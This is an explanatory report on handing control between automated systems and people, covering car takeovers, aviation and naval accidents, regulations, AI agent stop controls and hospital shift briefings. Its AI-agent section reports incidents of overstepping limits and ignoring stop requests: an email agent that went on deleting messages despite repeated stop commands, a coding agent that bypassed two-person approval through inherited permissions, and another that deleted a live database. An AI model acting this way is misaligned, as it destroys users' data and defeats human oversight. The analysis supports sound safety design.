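Experiments on automated driving give more exact figures for how long a takeover lasts, but researchers can count it as finished when the driver first reacts, when she controls the car steadily, or when she understands the traffic around her again.

Drivers' first reaction to a takeover warning is quick. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues that found a mean of 2.72 seconds. The mean was 2.69 seconds in one of the paper's own simulator experiments, where 29 participants typed city names or searched for a letter on a tablet until a warning appeared seven seconds before a collision. They took over by pressing a button on the steering wheel.

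Pressing a button shows that a driver has noticed the warning, but not that she knows what is on the road. The mean also leaves out unanswered warnings. Participants missed 15 warnings on a screen beside the steering wheel and only three in their line of sight.

Drivers need time to regain steady control after automation switches off. In the driving simulator study *Transition to Manual* (Merat and colleagues, 2014), people took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in its lane.

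To measure how long people take to understand the traffic around them, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each scene, they placed the cars they had seen on a plan of the road and indicated how fast each was going relative to their own car. Their placements stopped improving after about 7 to 12 seconds, but their estimates of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds, the longest time tested.

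These figures come from different tasks, so they can't go on a single timeline. The participants who watched traffic scenes weren't steering. Adams and Pew argue in *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* that maintaining situation awareness takes mental effort and competes with the task at hand. If so, a driver who is already steering would probably need longer than those participants did.

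A second experiment by Gomaa and colleagues suggests that drivers don't use extra time to look around. The researchers gave 37 people 4, 8 or 12 seconds' notice before the automation stopped. The participants took over after about 2.7, 3.4 and 3.7 seconds on average, so tripling the notice delayed them by only about one second. They felt less rushed with the longest notice than with the shortest, but the researchers found that the amount of notice had no effect on where they looked while driving.

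After taking over, the participants directed about 4% of their glances at the mirrors, compared with nearly 8% when they drove the whole way by hand. Yet their steering and speed were not measurably worse. Someone judging only by steering and speed might therefore think the drivers were fully back in control. The evidence on the mirrors is not strong, though, because a separate analysis of the mirrors alone found no significant difference, and looking at a mirror is only an indirect sign of awareness. The takeovers also involved no hazard, so the drivers had little reason to hurry or check for danger.

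Gomaa and colleagues recommend that warnings adapt to the driver and the surroundings, for example by giving more notice in heavy traffic. Both experiments used fixed displays and fixed warning times, so they did not test whether adaptive warnings work better.

Researchers also disagree about how much automation draws drivers' attention away from driving. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed for cars that steer and keep their speed but still need supervision. Some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road, but not all studies did.

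### Returning to interrupted work

A driver has most of what she needs to know in front of her. When people return to half-finished work at a desk, they also have to remember what they were going to do next. Altmann and Trafton (2002) explain how this works in *Memory for Goals*. In their theory, a goal is an ordinary memory with a level of activation, and people act on whichever goal is most active. Apart from a constant, the activation of a goal is roughly

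activation = ln(n / √T),

where T is the time since the person formed the goal and n is how often she has thought of it in that time. If T becomes four times as long, n has to double for the goal to stay equally active. Keeping a goal as active over an hour as over a minute would take nearly eight times as many reminders. People who are busy with something else don't remind themselves that often, so newer goals soon become more active than the suspended one.

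A cue can make the old goal active again only if the person has already connected the two. The cursor in a half-written sentence may remind its writer how she meant to finish it, but nobody else can learn that from the cursor. The interruption lag, the short time between a warning and the interruption itself, is therefore important in the theory, because people can use it to connect their goal with something they will see when they return. The resumption lag is the time between the end of the interruption and the person's first action on the old task.

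In *Task Interruption* (2004), Altmann and Trafton let some participants see the display of their main task during the interruption lag and hid it from others. Those who could see it resumed the task faster afterwards, which suggests that they had used cues on the screen to prepare.

The cue also has to be easy to notice. In *Huh, What Was I Doing?* (2005), Trafton, Altmann and Brock marked people's last action before the interruption with either a large red arrow or just the position of the cursor. Only the arrow helped people resume faster. It helped because the participants had performed the marked action themselves, so it could remind them what they had planned to do next.

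As in driving, people are still recovering after their first action. *Timecourse of Recovery from Task Interruption* (Altmann and Trafton, 2007) analysed over 13,000 interruptions of 239 people and found that people's responses kept getting faster for about 15 seconds after they resumed. A short resumption lag is a good sign, but it doesn't mean that someone is working normally again.

### Air France 447

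On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, describes in its *Final Report* (2012) how the pilots had to take over suddenly with very little explanation.

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet, with two co-pilots in charge while the captain rested outside the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the speed readings began to disagree. The autopilot and the automatic thrust control switched off. The flight controls also changed to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which is a loss of lift that happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle.

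One of the co-pilots said almost at once that he had the controls. The takeover was fast if measured by his first reaction. But he pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. It was stalling less than a minute after the autopilot had switched off.

The aircraft's computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but the crew got no clear message about it. The crew noticed that they had lost their speed readings but did not carry out the procedure for this. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. Later the measured speed fell so low that the system treated the data as invalid, and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was correct, the data became valid again and the warning came back.

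The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot had switched off. He had missed the start of the problem, and the co-pilots told him that they had lost control of the aircraft and didn't understand what was happening. The aircraft hit the water less than three minutes later, and none of the three had identified the stall.

Much of this fits Bainbridge's argument. According to the BEA, the co-pilots had no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude, or in handling unreliable speed readings there. They also had to work out what was wrong while already flying the aircraft. But one accident can't show how often such takeovers fail. The BEA examined earlier cases of similar aircraft losing their speed readings in cruise, and those crews had kept control. The BEA also lists the pilot's inappropriate control inputs among the causes, so the sudden handoff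 is only part of the explanation.

### Coming back to a software agent after an hour

Suppose the tenant who is moving house leaves her agent to work for an hour and then has to take over. She made none of the decisions during that hour, so she has no running picture of the work, like an operator who walks into the control room at the start of a shift. This part of Bainbridge's argument should carry over well to AI agents, because it depends on who has been making the decisions, not on the kind of machine. An agent that both chooses and carries out the actions is also at the high end of the scale in the lumberjack experiments.

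The difference between reacting and understanding should also apply to handoffs from AI agents. A designer who measures how quickly people respond to an agent's request could easily mistake a fast click for a successful takeover.

Cues will probably help her with only part of the work. A note she wrote before leaving may remind her why the electricity has to stay on until the 2nd. But no cue can remind her that the agent has booked a smaller van, because she never knew it. The memory-for-goals theory covers people's own suspended plans, not what an agent has done in their absence. She needs new information about the agent's work, and whether a summary on her return is enough is a separate question.

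The figures in seconds should not apply here, because the tenant can usually pause the agent and read. This is Bainbridge's easier case, in which stopping does little harm. Taking over becomes harder if the agent has already sent a cancellation that somebody else will act on.

An hour is also too short for the tenant to lose any skills. Bainbridge's worry about fading knowledge may apply if the tenant lets agents handle her contracts for years, but many people never had the skills for the work they give to agents. The limits of vigilance also matter little here, because the tenant hasn't been watching.

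Commentators have already applied Bainbridge's argument to office work. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a practitioner's blog post, applies it to AI agents that a human monitors, but it argues by analogy and has no measurements of people taking over from an agent.

The tenant may well need much more time than a driver. A driver mostly needs to know where the other cars are now, but the tenant also needs to know what the agent agreed to 40 minutes ago, which the page open on her screen may not show. Research on programmers gives a rough idea of how long catching up can take. Parnin and Rugaber (2011), in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, analysed 10,000 recorded sessions of 86 programmers. The programmers started editing code again within a minute in only about 10% of the sessions, and they nearly always looked at other parts of the program first. Most were presumably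 returning to their own work, so people returning to an agent's work will probably take at least as long.

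## How does each party know who is in control?

The tenant has to find out whether her agent is still working before she catches up on what it did during the hour. If she wrongly thinks the agent stopped when she opened her laptop, they may both ring the van company, and if each leaves the call to the other, nobody will ring.

When control passes between a person and a software agent, one party has to state who has it and the other has to acknowledge this. The handover must be explicit because the agent may be working in a window the person can't see, and it can't detect that the person has sat down at their desk.

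### How pilots exchange the controls

In an aircraft with two sets of controls, either pilot can steer, so the US Federal Aviation Administration teaches pilots a fixed three-step exchange for handing over control. The pilot who is flying says "You have the flight controls." The other takes hold of them and answers "I have the flight controls." The first pilot repeats "You have the flight controls", lets go, and looks to check that the other is flying.

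The first pilot offers control to a particular person in the opening sentence but keeps flying. The second pilot's answer confirms that she heard the offer and accepts responsibility. The first pilot then repeats the opening sentence, so the second knows that her answer was heard and that nobody else is steering. If the offer or the answer goes unheard, the first pilot is still flying, so a missed sentence may briefly leave both pilots holding the controls but shouldn't leave the aircraft with no one flying it.

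The exchange settles only who is flying. One of the co-pilots on Air France 447 announced at once that he had the controls, but this didn't help either co-pilot understand what was wrong with the aircraft.

### The collision of the USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait when it turned into the tanker's path. The collision killed ten of the destroyer's sailors and injured 48, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019).

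The destroyer's helmsman had been handling both the steering and the throttles. The trade magazine Professional Mariner reports that the commanding officer wanted to split the job so that it would not overwhelm one person in a very busy waterway. The helmsman was to keep the steering while a second sailor took the throttles at the lee helm, a neighbouring control station.

According to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the crew accidentally transferred the steering to the lee helm along with the throttles. They also "un-ganged" the throttles, so the port and starboard controls no longer moved together.

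The helmsman couldn't steer and reported a loss of steering. According to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, the steering worked the whole time, but control of it had moved to another station. The helmsman couldn't easily tell this from a steering failure, because a disconnected helm feels much like one connected to a broken rudder.

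The crew therefore believed they had a fault, when they needed to find out which station controlled the steering. According to The Maritime Executive, the Navy found that several people on the bridge lacked basic knowledge of how control of steering and thrust moves between stations. It also found that the commanding officer had ordered the shift without clear notification, and that the senior officers did not question the helmsman's report.

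About three minutes passed between that report and the collision, according to the engineering news site GlobalSpec. The NTSB concluded that three things together brought the ship into the tanker's path. The helmsman couldn't hold the course, and the mismatched throttles pushed the ship unevenly. Steering had by then passed to a third station, a backup position called after steering, where someone briefly but significantly turned the rudder to port.

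The NTSB found that the design of the stations' touch screens made the crew's errors more likely. An operator with a hand on two mechanical levers can feel when they are no longer aligned, but with a touch screen he has to look and know what to look for. The Navy announced in 2019 that it would go back to mechanical controls on its destroyers. The crew was also running the system in backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against transferring the steering by accident.

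Better screens alone might not have prevented the accident. The NTSB attributed it mainly to the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge (statement of probable cause, reprinted by USNI Blog).

A spoken exchange covering only the throttles would not have revealed the mistake either. Nobody offered the steering because nobody meant to transfer it, and the sailor at the lee helm couldn't accept control he didn't know he had. To catch the mistake, the crew would have needed to check which station held each control after the transfer.

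### A car that asks the driver to take over

Rules for automated driving show how a machine can explicitly transfer control to a person. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, which steers and controls the speed at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. Unlike the partly automated cars discussed earlier, a car under this regulation drives itself until it hands control back with a transition demand, a request to the driver to take over.

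How early the request must come depends on the reason for it. If the reason is known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the system must issue the request early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver does not respond. For an unexpected event such as roadworks, or for a fault, the system must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem.

| Time after the demand starts | What the car does |
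|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual warning with a sound, a vibration or both, and suspends films or other distractions on its screens. It keeps driving. |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the warning stronger and, if the car is moving, adds a vibration or other warning the driver can feel. |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver hasn't taken over, starts a minimum risk manoeuvre. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally no harder than 4 m/s². |
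| After stopping | Switches the system off and stays put until someone drives manually. The driver can't use the system again until the next engine start. |

After a severe failure, the car may begin this manoeuvre immediately. The driver can still take over while it is under way.

A driver accepts control by taking hold of the wheel, but the system also has to confirm that she is attentive, for example because she is looking at the road or the mirrors. She can also take over by overriding the steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. The off switch must have some protection against accidental use, such as requiring a double press. This makes it harder to take over by flinching, which the driver in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* described.

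When the system switches off, it must signal this visually. It also must not switch to another function that continuously steers or controls the speed. That rule prevents the kind of surprise Degani had with his cruise control.

The car also checks beforehand whether the driver could accept control. It must have detected at least two signs that she is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns her, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it starts a transition demand. It starts one sooner if she unbuckles her seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

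This is the best-specified handoff between a person and a machine in this area. The car keeps driving until the driver accepts control or the car has stopped, so there is never a time when nobody is responsible. But the car's attention test shows only that the driver is looking in the right direction. Judging by Lu, Coster and de Winter's experiment, a driver who takes the wheel after three seconds can pass that test and still know little about the traffic. The regulation also allows the car to stop in a motorway lane if it can't reach a better place, which is only relatively safe.

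On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving systems. The regulations do not cover assisted driving. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes related amendments made so that existing rules still apply to vehicles without traditional driver controls. A passenger can't steer a car that has no steering wheel, so its fallback has to work without a human driver.

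WAM expected the rules to start in about a month, but a UN official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected them to start in January 2027. The later date looks right, because the United Nations (2026) notified countries of the adopted regulation only on 30 July and gave them the chance to object.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is much less specific. It requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also stay aware that they may rely on it too much. They have to be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and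 to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

The article sets no times like the car's 4 and 10 seconds, and it doesn't specify how a person accepts control or what the system does if nobody responds. These omissions are understandable in a law that covers uses ranging from exam marking to border control, but they leave the provider to design the handoff. A safe state is particularly hard to define for an agent halfway through a task.

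These duties have not started yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Even then, an agent that only books vans would probably not count as high-risk.

### Pause, stop, takeover and revocation

Once a car has stopped, none of its earlier actions are still in progress, but a software agent may have already sent three emails and a payment by the time its user presses a button to intervene. The button's effect on the agent doesn't determine what happens to those emails and that payment.

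| Control | What happens to the agent | What happens to actions already sent |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | It starts no new steps but keeps its plan and its access to accounts. | They go ahead. Replies may arrive while nobody is reading them. |
| Stop | It ends the task. Its access usually remains, so someone can start it again. | They go ahead. A step that was under way may remain half done. |
| Takeover | The person acts in its place, and it should hold off until she hands the task back. | They go ahead. Replies may still go to the agent, so the person may not see them. |
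| Revocation of access | Services refuse its new requests, whether or not it is still running. | They go ahead. A service may also keep accepting an existing login until it expires. |

The table gives the words' ordinary meanings, and products may differ. No button in the agent's window can recall a letter that the electricity company has already received. To undo the cancellation, the tenant has to ask the company to reinstate the contract, and the company may refuse. If the agent has scheduled a message through another service, stopping the agent may not stop the message. When nobody yet knows whether an action took effect, that uncertainty needs its own entry in the record of the work.

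Feng and colleagues left open whether a step that is under way should finish. The answer probably depends on the step. If the agent is deleting photographs, it should stop at once. But if it has ended the old electricity contract and is about to sign the new one, stopping immediately would leave the flat without a supplier. A pause button could let the agent finish a short list of such paired steps, as long as it shows the user that the agent is doing so.

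Unlike the other controls, revoking an agent's access doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. It is also the bluntest control, because an agent that has lost its access can't clean up after itself. And it only works if the person knows what access the agent has. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at Amazon in which a coding agent called Kiro took on an engineer's task and inherited the elevated permissions the company had given the engineer for their own role. This let Kiro bypass the two-person approval that changes to live systems normally need, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly 13 hours.

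### When the stop doesn't work

Wang and colleagues classified 695 publicly reported incidents. One of their categories, "intervention or handoff failure", covers cases where someone has recognised a problem but an attempt to stop the system, override it, escalate or transfer the work to a human doesn't restore human control.

Wang and colleagues found 42 such incidents. In 25, the system had low autonomy, meaning that the user took part in each step. In the other 17, it had high autonomy and took the lead. These counts don't suggest that low autonomy is riskier, because the whole collection contains 453 incidents at low autonomy and 242 at high autonomy. Wang and colleagues also point out that their counts describe what people reported, not how often things go wrong.

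How the attempts failed is more informative. At low autonomy, the objection usually reached the system, which carried on regardless. For example, users of the companion chatbot Replika told it to stop making sexual advances, and it continued or made more. At high autonomy, the attempt to stop the system did not affect work already under way. A bot at an Australian telecommunications company kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff were trying to stop it. Stopping the bot would not have recalled the technicians already on the road.

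In the best-known case, a director of AI alignment at Meta was using OpenClaw, software for running a personal AI agent, on her Gmail inbox. Wang and colleagues recount that the agent began deleting her emails in bulk and she repeatedly told it to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she said. By the time she got to her computer and ended the program, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

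She reportedly said the inbox was so large that the agent condensed its earlier conversation to save space and lost her instruction to check with her before acting. If so, that explains why the deletion began, but not why she couldn't stop it. That was probably because she was typing her stop commands to the agent itself. Wang and colleagues argue that a prohibition in a prompt is a request that the agent weighs against others and may not follow. Ending the program worked because it didn't require the agent to read or obey anything.

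The same thing happened elsewhere in the collection. People who regained control generally did so from outside the interaction, with a second device, through an administrator or, in one case, with the help of police officers who unplugged a smart speaker. This suggests that a stop button should act on the running program or its access to accounts, and should work from every device the person can use to instruct the agent.

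Even a working stop button would be too late for some failures. Wang and colleagues separately count 60 incidents, 54 of them at high autonomy, in which people could see the problem but had no meaningful chance to prevent it. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. A handoff can't help that quickly, so protection has to come from limits set beforehand on what the agent may do.

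### When the user can't tell who is acting

In September 2026, Meta tested an arrangement in which someone other than the agent or its user could take control. Its personal agent Muse can phone businesses for its user, for example to book a haircut. Koebler (2026) reports in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* that, according to an internal post to employees, Muse could now pass such requests to a trained "human agent", who would place the call.

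According to *Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, Meta switched the concierge on for half of its employees, who could opt out by joining a group. One reason for using humans was that some businesses hang up on machines. An employee said his insurance company kept hanging up when it heard the caller was an AI. In some tests, calls by humans succeeded 95 to 98% of the time, more often than calls by the AI.

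At least one tester learned only after the call that a human had made it. In an internal comment that Koebler quotes, an employee wrote that this tester had shared information on the assumption that only an AI would handle it. A Meta vice-president conceded that starting the test without proper disclosure "was a miss", and the company withdrew the feature for the time being. A spokesperson said that employees had responded overwhelmingly positively and that Meta would release the feature only with proper disclosures. The test was internal, and Koebler notes that it isn't clear how often a human made the call.

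The practice is older than Muse. In *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, Shivam cites Google's 2019 figures for Duplex, its system for phoning restaurants. About a quarter of the calls started with a human caller, and 15% of those that started with the AI needed a human to step in, so roughly 36 of every 100 calls needed a person.

Such a handoff may go well for the contractor and the software, since the contractor knows he has the call and the software registers the transfer. But the user, who delegated the task and whose details the contractor reads, doesn't know that a human has taken over. She might tell an AI about a medical problem so that it can book the right appointment, but not a stranger in a call centre. She also can't take over sensibly if she is wrong about whom she would be interrupting.

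### A minimal transfer protocol

The cases have enough in common to suggest a minimal protocol with four steps.

- **Offer.** The party in control states what it is passing on and to whom, and stays in control for now. It lists accounts or controls separately if they can move separately.
- **Accept.** The receiver takes control by a deliberate act that she is unlikely to perform by accident.
- **Confirm.** The former holder can no longer act, and everyone whose work or information is involved can see who now has control.
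- **Fallback.** If nobody accepts by a set time, the party in control does something that both sides agreed on beforehand.

The protocol needs one exception that lets a person take control without an offer, since an agent that is making a mistake is unlikely to offer it. UN Regulation 157, for example, lets the driver override the system.

| Case | Offer | Accept | Confirm | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
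| Pilots' exchange | Spoken | Spoken, with hands on the controls | Repeated, followed by a look | The first pilot keeps flying |
| Steering on the McCain | None | None | None | Backup steering, which the crew used while misjudging the problem |
| UN Regulation 157 | Warning signals | Hands on the wheel and attention, or an override | Visual signal that the system is off | The car stops |
| OpenClaw inbox | Not needed | Stop commands from a phone | None, and the deletion continued | Ending the program at the computer |
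| Muse test | The AI passes on the request | The contractor places the call | At least one user learned only afterwards | None reported |

Confirmation was missing in all three cases that went wrong, each time in a different way. The McCain's crew needed to see which station held each control. The OpenClaw user needed proof that the agent could no longer delete anything. A chat reply such as "OK, stopping" would not have been proof, because the agent could write it and carry on deleting. A message from the mail service that it had cut off the agent's access would have been much better evidence. With Muse, the confirmation had to reach someone outside the exchange before the call, while the user could still refuse.

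This argument rests on a few cases, picked because their handoffs were well documented or went badly, and it doesn't show how many failures the protocol would prevent. The protocol also has drawbacks. Feng and colleagues discuss modes in which the user has to supervise the agent directly during sensitive work, and note that triggering them too often interrupts people with excessive transfers of control. Wang and colleagues add that an approval step can become a formality. A tenant who has to accept control twenty times a day will soon accept without reading. It therefore makes sense to keep the full exchange for work in which two parties acting at once, or nobody acting, could do real damage. When people and agents edit the same document side by side, there may be no single holder of control to confirm.

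The fallback is harder to choose for an agent than for a car. A car that stops is usually safer than one that drives on without a capable driver. But if the tenant's agent asks her at eleven whether to confirm the van and she doesn't answer, stopping means losing the reservation at noon, while confirming commits her to a van she may not want. No general rule can settle this, so when she delegates the job, she has to tell the agent which mistake she would rather risk.

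## What have hospitals and control rooms learned about briefing the next person?

The receiver learns from a clean exchange of control that the work is now hers, but not how it stands, so shift workers brief their replacements on what has happened, what is pending and what could go wrong. Hospitals and control rooms hold such briefings every day, and researchers have tested ways to improve them on thousands of patients. This makes them the best-tested model for a briefing between an agent and a person, although both parties in shift briefings are human and usually trained for the same job.

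In 1995, surgeons in Tampa amputated the wrong leg of a patient named Willie King. Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004), in *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, name a handoff between two nurses as one contributing factor. A clerk had entered the wrong leg for the operation, and the nurses' briefing did not cover this.

A similar omission preceded the explosion on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, on 6 July 1988. The explosion and fire killed 167 people. According to Lord Cullen's public inquiry, the day shift had removed a safety valve from one of two pumps and covered the opening with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. The night shift knew the pump was out of service, but not that its valve was missing. When the other pump stopped that evening, the operators tried to restart the first one, and the inquiry concluded that this most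 likely caused the leak that led to the explosion. A work permit for the valve existed, but the people who restarted the pump did not learn about the missing valve from the permit or the shift briefing.

### How four control rooms do it

To learn how people guard against such losses, Patterson and colleagues reviewed 422 hours of earlier observations in space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear plants, a US railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. They looked for 21 strategies and found 19 of them in at least one setting.

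All the briefings the researchers observed were face-to-face conversations, typically lasting one to 15 minutes. The incoming person raised topics too, which made it less likely that both would forget something. In 16 handoffs between mission controllers, the researchers counted 75 questions. Most were meant to get more detail, confirm an understanding or open a new topic, but eight, such as "Do you know that for sure?", were meant to catch errors. Someone who arrives fresh is more likely to notice that a colleague is stuck on a wrong explanation.

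In every setting except ambulance dispatch, incoming staff also scanned recent log entries before the briefing, and nuclear operators walked along the control panels to check displays and alarms themselves. This leaves more of the briefing for what the displays don't show. Ambulance dispatchers, for instance, don't normally tell each other where the ambulances are, because a map shows that. They mention an ambulance whose position on the map is wrong, or one with a broken stretcher.

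Mission controllers passed on the plan and their opinions of it. One outgoing controller thought the crew should switch off a leaking power unit during the shuttle's return to Earth. His successor heard this view in the briefing, so he could defend it if somebody reopened the decision, which a list of decisions without the reasons would not have prepared him to do.

In all four settings, people also finished short critical activities before they handed over responsibility. Outgoing mission controllers then stayed beside their successors for an hour and could correct misunderstandings as they arose. In the other settings, the outgoing person was rarely available after the briefing.

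Observers in the four settings saw nobody repeat the information back or go through it in the same order every time. *Conceptualizing handover strategies at change of shift in the emergency department* checked for the same list of strategies in hospitals and also found no complete readback, although staff did check individual facts.

Patterson and colleagues described what experienced people do, but did not measure whether any strategy prevented mistakes. The original observers had been studying other questions, so they may have missed some strategies.

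### I-PASS

The two habits missing from the control rooms are central to I-PASS, a format that doctors at several North American children's hospitals developed for handing over patients at the end of a shift. Each letter stands for one part of the briefing. The example in the table is invented.

| Field | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How worried the next doctor should be | Stable for now, but she could get worse tonight. |
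| Patient summary | Who the patient is, why she came in, what has happened since, and the current assessment and plan | A four-year-old with pneumonia, admitted yesterday. She is on antibiotics and needs a little oxygen. |
| Action list | What the next doctor has to do | Check the blood test at 10 pm. |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might happen, and what to do if it does | If she needs more oxygen, examine her again and call the senior doctor. |
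| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor restates the main points and asks questions | "So she's the one to watch, and I check her blood at ten." |

Illness severity comes first because a doctor on night duty may receive many unfamiliar patients and has to know which ones need attention. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* points out that doctors also have less senior supervision at night.

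A contingency plan lets the outgoing doctor's knowledge of the patient guide decisions after he goes home. For example, he may know that a child's oxygen needs rose quickly the night before, and he can turn that into an if-then instruction. The action list can't do this because it includes only tasks already known to be necessary.

When the incoming doctor restates the briefing, the outgoing doctor learns what she has understood while he can still correct her. If she leaves out the blood test, he can mention it again, but he would not notice the gap if she only nodded or signed.

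### The trial in nine hospitals

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) tested I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. At each hospital, researchers counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, then counted them again during the same months a year later. They reviewed 10,740 admissions in total.

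The programme included training and feedback as well as a form. The residents, who are doctors in specialist training, attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role play. Senior doctors watched their handoffs and gave them feedback. Every patient was to have both a written and a spoken handoff.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
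| Harm that no one could have prevented, per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Diagnostic errors per 100 admissions | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors per 100 admissions | 12.0 | 11.1 |
| Minutes of spoken handoff per patient | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Medication errors, the largest group, fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant. Spoken handoffs did not get measurably longer, and residents spent about as much time with patients and at the computer as before. The training was the only noticeable extra demand on staff time.

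A before-and-after design can't show that the programme caused the improvement. All nine hospitals adopted it, so none served as a comparison. Anything else that made the wards safer in the same months would look like an effect of I-PASS. The nurses who searched for errors also knew whether the programme had started.

The hospitals started the programme at three different times, so a single outside event is a less likely explanation for the results. Two doctors classified each suspected error without knowing which period it came from, though they agreed on only about 70% of the cases before discussing them. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, as one would expect if the programme worked by preventing mistakes.

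But the results varied a lot between hospitals. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine. The hospital that improved most went from 54 to 30 errors per 100 admissions, and without it the overall drop would be about 17% instead of 23%. At one hospital errors rose from 22 to 26 per 100 admissions, which may be due to chance. Briefings improved at all nine, so better briefings were evidently not enough to reduce errors everywhere.

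The trial also can't show which part of the programme mattered, because the restatement, the form, the training and the senior doctors' feedback all began at the same time.

### Later results

The developers repeated the programme on a larger scale with much less funding per hospital. Starmer, Spector and colleagues followed 2,735 residents at 32 hospitals, in adult medicine as well as paediatrics (*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, 2023). The share of spoken handoffs that usually or always contained all five parts rose from 20% to 66%, and the share of written ones rose from 10% to 74%. Good restatements by the receiver rose from 31% to 83%.

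Residents also reported 47% less harm, both major and minor, from poor handoffs. This evidence is weaker than the 2014 study's because nobody checked patients' records. The residents knew the programme had started, and only 59% of the surveys came back. Six of this study's researchers hold shares in a company that trains hospitals in I-PASS. They designed the study before the company existed, and statisticians without ties to it did the analysis.

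The most rigorous later test found no benefit to patients. Between July 2018 and May 2019, six paediatric intensive care units in Argentina switched to I-PASS one after another, in random order. Doctors then included more of the required information in their handoffs, but preventable harm stayed at 60.4 events per 1,000 days in hospital. The data fit anything from a reduction of about a quarter to an increase of about a third. The briefing for each patient went from about 6.0 to 7.3 minutes, but the whole shift handoff did not take longer.

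One possible explanation is that intensive care staff already watch their patients so closely that they catch most of what a briefing leaves out. If so, a better briefing helps most where the receiver has few other chances to notice a problem, such as when a person takes over from an agent she hasn't been watching. No trial has tested this explanation.

Surgery shows a similar pattern. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022), eight of nine elements of the handoff notes were still better 18 months after the intervention. Readmissions and the complications the researchers counted did not change significantly. *Daily handover in surgery* reviewed 41 studies, of which 93% compared results before and after a change, and placed 73% in the lowest category of evidence.

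It is therefore well established that training and a fixed format make briefings more complete. The evidence that this prevents harm is encouraging, but most of it comes from the programme's developers.

### Can a form carry a briefing?

Critics object that standard formats treat the briefing as a packet that one person sends and the other receives. *Improving the Accuracy of the Gynaecology Handover Process* summarises work by Behara and colleagues, who saw a handoff as something both parties build together. The outgoing person doesn't know exactly what the incoming person needs to be told, and often finds out only from her questions. On this view, a form completed before the conversation is written before she can ask anything, and may discourage her from asking important questions.

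A form can also hide an unusual fact. Its designer chose the fields in advance, and a broken stretcher or a missing valve may not fit any of them. The writer may then leave the fact out or bury it in a long summary. The reader may not think to look for it, because a form with every field filled in looks like a full account.

But people often leave out ordinary facts too. In *Patient handoffs and multi-specialty trainee perspectives across an institution*, one trainee doctor wrote, "Biggest issue for me is that I forget to mention things", and expected a template to help. Before the 32 hospitals adopted I-PASS, four out of five of their spoken handoffs failed to include all five parts reliably. I-PASS also requires the receiver to restate the case and ask questions, which is some of the joint work that critics find missing.

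Control room staff may manage without a fixed order for briefings because they have good displays. Patterson and colleagues note that hospital staff have no comparable overview of their patients and so must pass on more in words. A list of topics becomes more useful when a briefing has to cover more.

The critics are probably right about forms used alone, but not about forms used to prepare a conversation. The trials described here can't settle this because none compared a form with the same form plus questions. But Piper Alpha suggests a small change to any form, which is to ask explicitly what is different from normal and what would be dangerous to restart. The writer may still not think of the right fact, but the form will have a place to record it.

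### When a language model drafts the note

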